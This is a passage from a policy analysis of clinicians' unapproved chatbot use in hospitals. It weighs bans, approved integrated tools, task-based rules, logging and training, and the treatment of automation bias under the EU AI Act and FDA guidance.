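A ban would also take away good advice. In several trials, doctors with a chatbot did better than doctors without one, so a hospital that enforces a ban may cause errors that a chatbot would have prevented. Those errors won't appear under "AI" in its incident reports. Supporters of a ban can answer that the trials used vignettes, and that the large Kenyan trial found no clear benefit in patients' outcomes. The case for prohibiting unreviewed use is much stronger for translation into Somali, where the doctor can't check the result and machine translation has a poor record, than for a question about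 drug interactions.

### Where bans fail

Bans can fail in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Way a ban fails | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Phones get around the block | A phone on mobile data doesn't use the hospital's network | How many staff switch to their phones |
| The workload remains | Staff in surveys gave speed as a main reason for using unapproved tools | That less work would make them stop |
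| Staff hide their use | Some British GPs who reported a ban had also used the tools | That a ban makes staff less willing to report errors |
| The habit of trusting advice remains | People in experiments also followed wrong alerts and advice labelled as human | That staff banned from chatbots will trust other software just as much |

A network block can look far more effective than it is. In this invented example, staff ask a chatbot 1,000 questions a week before the hospital blocks it:

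| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on hospital computers | 600 | 0 |
| Questions on personal phones | 400 | 800 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 800 |
| Questions in the hospital's log | 600 | 0 |

The log records no further use, but actual use has fallen by only a fifth. Bluesight, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals, lists free ChatGPT and Gemini sessions among the things that hospital compliance systems can't see. The company profits from concern about unseen use, but it is true that these systems can't see conversations on a private phone.

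Even in this example, the block may do some good. On a hospital computer, a doctor can paste a whole discharge letter into a chatbot in seconds. On a phone, he has to retype it, so he may leave out the name and everything else the chatbot doesn't need. He could also photograph the screen, which would send the chatbot more than he meant to share and might leave a copy in his photo library. Nobody appears to have measured whether retyping or photographing is more common.

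The effort of using the permitted tool also matters. Harvey Castro, a physician, describes a night shift on which the hospital's approved AI tool requires two logins and runs only on a desktop computer, while the chatbot on the doctor's phone opens with one tap. His example is only an illustration, but it explains how a doctor with no objection to the rules might break them several times a night.

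The worst effect of a ban could be to discourage staff from reporting chatbot errors. A junior doctor who realizes that a chatbot missed a drug interaction would have to admit misconduct to warn his colleagues. Lifting a ban doesn't guarantee that staff will report errors, though. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs found no incident reports mentioning AI, even though staff were allowed to use chatbots. A hospital could keep the ban and promise not to punish staff who report their own mistakes, but none of the research described here tested that arrangement.

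A ban on chatbots also does not address the other software that staff trust. The nurse who gave diltiazem instead of Dilantin followed a dispensing cabinet that her hospital had bought and approved. If the junior doctor gives up his chatbot but assumes a prescription is safe because the prescribing system shows no alert, he will still miss the simvastatin whenever nobody has entered it in the record.

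### The investigation of European hospitals

Júlia Keserű, a digital technology researcher, published an investigation of AI in European hospitals on 24 November 2026 with Liberties, a network of civil-liberties organizations. 商傳媒's *歐盟法規重疊難遵從 歐洲醫師私用ChatGPT引發病患隱私隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese account of EUobserver's coverage, describes more than 50 in-depth interviews with hospital staff, academics and patients' advocates. The interviewees said that doctors under pressure were using ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products for help with diagnosis or paperwork, without formal approval from their hospitals. Some doctors entered patient data without removing identifying details.

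The investigation links this behaviour to overlapping EU rules. Hospital managers found the rules on data protection and AI burdensome, often contradictory and very difficult to comply with in full. European health-AI start-ups, some with EU funding, struggled to meet the conditions for supplying public hospitals. According to the investigation, the rules kept approved tools out of the hospitals, so doctors used their own. Keserű said there were too many rules and they were too complicated, but warned that simplifying them by weakening patients' rights would create new risks.

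In *Keserű Júlia* (2026), an interview published by the Hungarian news site Qubit, Keserű described hospitals that used AI almost everywhere and one where staff asked what artificial intelligence was. She said the widest gap was between university hospitals and ordinary public ones, not between western and eastern Europe. She also said that AI functions often arrive in ordinary software updates, and that a hospital that turns them off may lose the supplier's support. A hospital that bans ChatGPT could therefore find a month later that its record system has started drafting text with a similar model.

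Interviews are a good way to learn why people break a rule, since a doctor may explain in an hour-long conversation what she wouldn't report on a form, but they can't show how many people break it. An even split across the nine countries where Liberties has partners on the project would give about six interviews per country, and only some of the interviewees worked in hospitals. People who agree to discuss AI and patients' rights may also have stronger views than their colleagues.

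The organizations behind the project had taken a position before the results were in. *Safe AI For Patients*, by Simon and Day, announced the project during data collection and already described AI in health care as a potential threat to privacy. The plan included freedom-of-information requests to public hospitals and regulators, which can produce contracts and policies and are less open to this kind of selection. The second part of the investigation, due in January 2027, will cover hospitals' internal rules, what happens to patient data and what patients think.

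The complaint about complexity has independent support. The OECD's *AI in healthcare* recommends consolidated guidance on the GDPR, the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. HealthAI's *Translating the EU AI Act into Action* (2026) adds that companies and hospitals face duties under the AI Act before the EU has supplied the tools it considers necessary to meet them. Neither point establishes that the rules cause private chatbot use. American doctors and nurses, who work under none of these laws, also use unapproved tools. Time pressure and the lack of a good approved tool exist in both Europe and the United States, so simpler rules would probably help only if they led hospitals to provide a better tool.

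### Giving staff an approved chatbot

A hospital can offer a chatbot under its own contract and let staff open it with their usual work account (single sign-on). The contract can forbid the company to train its models on staff questions, and the hospital can keep a record of those questions. Mount Sinai Health System in New York has put OpenEvidence directly inside its electronic patient record for the whole clinical team. In December 2026, OpenEvidence began offering such systemwide installations free to all US hospitals (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*).

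A free product still needs scrutiny. STAT's *OpenEvidence makes its pitch to hospitals. ‘We’re not crazy monsters’* describes how the company became popular by going directly to doctors, which avoided the usual hospital purchasing process, and how it earns money from advertising. A hospital that installs the product because its doctors already use it could approve it without the checks that approval should involve.

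OpenAI has also linked ChatGPT for Healthcare to Epic's widely used medical record system, so a doctor can ask which blood tests to review before an appointment without retyping the patient's history. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare* reports OpenAI's own evaluation, in which physicians gave 4,363 ratings across 27 uses. They rated 99.1% of the responses safe and 93% good or better for accuracy. If the 99.1% is a share of all the ratings, about 39 ratings did not judge the response safe. The figures don't show whether a busy doctor would notice those responses.

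If the chatbot had access to the woman's record, the junior doctor in the opening case could no longer forget to mention simvastatin or misread a blood test when typing it in. But the chatbot's answer would still omit anything missing from the record, and it might look more trustworthy because it quoted the woman's own results.

Supporters of approved tools expect them to draw staff away from unapproved ones. *Free, open and unaccountable?*, an article on the website of the medical publisher Elsevier, which sells AI products to clinicians, argues that hospitals should make safe, governed tools the easy choice. However, no before-and-after study appears to have measured whether an approved chatbot reduces unapproved use. DHInsights' *Shadow AI emerges as one of healthcare’s biggest security risks* (2026) claims that many American clinicians use unapproved tools even when they have approved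 ones.

In the poll by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, 17% of GPs used an AI tool from their practice, including 4% who also used one they had obtained themselves. So roughly a quarter of GPs who used a practice tool also used their own (4 ÷ 17), compared with about one in eight of the other GPs (11 ÷ 83). This suggests that supplying a tool won't end private use. It doesn't mean that approved tools encourage unapproved use, because a GP who likes AI is more likely to use both.

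One European hospital built an assistant that runs entirely inside its own network. Over five months, more than a thousand staff used it regularly, mostly to look up information or summarize patients' records. These figures don't show whether it replaced public chatbots, because some staff may have stopped using ChatGPT while others may never have used a chatbot before.

To measure how an approved chatbot affects the use of unapproved ones, a hospital group could introduce it at randomly chosen sites first and survey staff anonymously at all its sites before and after. Network logs alone would miss use on personal phones. The survey should also measure total chatbot use. Suppose questions to unapproved chatbots fall from 1,000 to 500 a week while staff ask the approved one 2,500. The privacy risk has roughly halved, but staff now read three times as many answers, some of which will be wrong,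 so there are more opportunities for automation bias.

### Rules by type of data or task

A narrower rule could forbid the riskiest uses and leave the rest alone. Applied to the junior doctor's three requests, it might look like this:

| Request | Needs identifying details | Can he check the answer? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of the muscle pain | No | Partly, from the record and an examination | Allow without identifying details |
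| Interactions among eleven medicines | No | Yes, in a drug database | Allow in addition to the database |
| Discharge instructions in Somali | No, if he removes them first | No | Allow only with a qualified translator's review |

The second row may cover a lot of use. ICT&health's *What happens to the data that doctors enter in ChatGPT?* cites a Fierce Healthcare survey of 107 GPs in which 60% used LLMs to check drug interactions, and warns that a single question can break data rules. The third row follows the American rule on machine translation, which requires human review of critical text.

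The doctor has to sort his own question into the right row, which is the weak point. Removing the name from a medicines list takes a few seconds, but removing every identifying detail from a three-page letter uses up much of the time the chatbot saves. He may also remove something that matters, such as the dates that show the muscle pain began after the antibiotic. He could write "pain began four days after starting clarithromycin" instead, and a good policy would include such examples. Rules based on the task can also be hard to apply. The Czech AI association warns in Lupa.cz's *Někteří ve zdravotnictví si vypomáhají s dotazy na ChatGPT* that a tool asked only to tidy a clinical text may change its meaning, add conclusions or suggest treatment.

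### Logs and training

A hospital can use a log to reconstruct what a chatbot told a doctor, as the researchers at Penda did when they traced harmful advice into officers' notes. This works only if each person has their own account. TecnoAndroid's *AI in ospedale* reports that Italian doctors and nurses often use free accounts or share one with colleagues, which makes it impossible to tell who entered what. It recommends that hospitals first list the tools staff actually use and then give everyone an individual login.

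Logs may also become evidence in court. Balonis (2026), in *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question*, argues that an AI framework from the American Medical Association shifts liability towards health systems, which will therefore need records of who had access to what data. He has a commercial interest in this argument, as he is head of information security at Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data. An access log shows only that a doctor opened a record, so to investigate a wrong prescription, the hospital would also need the question put to the chatbot, its answer and the model version.

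Someone has to review the logs of chatbot use. Bluesight says the average hospital generates 60 million events worth auditing, far too many to review by hand. A hospital could instead check a random sample of chatbot answers each month and look up what the doctor did next. This would give it an error rate for its own patients and staff, which no published test can provide. If managers used the logs to discipline people for asking basic questions, some would go back to using chatbots on their own phones.

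Training is the easiest measure to add, but no trial has tested its effect on automation bias. It may still teach doctors to keep patients' names out of their questions, which is a simpler skill than recognizing a plausible mistake.

### Over-reliance in product law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system.

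Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since the Australian students followed wrong alerts despite a warning and the doctors in Pakistan scored lower because of planted errors despite their training. A maker that relied on a warning message to satisfy this part of Article 14 would have little evidence that the message protected patients. A test with planted errors in which clinicians rejected the system's wrong answers would be much stronger evidence, though Article 14 doesn't specify such a test.

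The article doesn't yet apply to medical products. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had moved its duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

To count as high-risk by this route, a medical AI tool must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside body to assess it (Legal 500, *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare*, 2026). Whether software is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell their ordinary chatbots for any task, so one doctor asking a chatbot about muscle pain doesn't make it a medical device. In the opinion piece *Shadow IA en Salud*, the Spanish doctor Trujillo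 (2026) calls unapproved AI use in health care a gap that the European AI law can't close.

The boundary is less clear for a hospital that officially adopts a general-purpose chatbot. Under Article 25, an organization that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of the system's maker. A hospital that told its doctors to use ChatGPT for diagnosis might therefore face heavier obligations than one that banned it but ignored doctors using it on their phones. Hospitals could respond by limiting official chatbots to paperwork, but even that may not avoid those obligations, since Legal 500 reports a push to treat AI scribes as medical devices.

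Strict product law can also remove specialized tools while leaving general ones available. Telecare Aware, a health technology news site, reported in 2026 that OpenEvidence had withdrawn from the UK and the EU over compliance with the AI Act. A doctor in Berlin who wanted a cited answer would then have one fewer product made for clinicians, but could still use general-purpose chatbots.

American law exempts some decision software from device regulation altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

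1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can see the reasons will use them to catch mistakes. The experiment with CORA, the retrieval program for skin disease, casts doubt on this. Doctors who had to rate the cited passages still often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A product can therefore meet the wording of the exemption without helping clinicians catch its mistakes, which is the exemption's purpose.

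The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains these conditions in guidance for companies. In the 2022 version, the agency named automation bias and suggested it was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list of options. The agency relaxed its position in January 2026, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

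The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues does not support the original suggestion. Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice more often when it came as a list than when it came as a single diagnosis, though the two formats were tested on different sets of cases. A wrong single recommendation can still do harm, whether or not the FDA treats the software as a device.

When a junior doctor uses his phone to ask a general-purpose chatbot about a patient, neither Article 14 of the EU AI Act nor the FDA's guidance requires anyone to have tested whether doctors notice when the chatbot is wrong. Like the Act, the FDA looks mainly at what a maker intends its product to do, and it doesn't regulate how individual doctors practise medicine.
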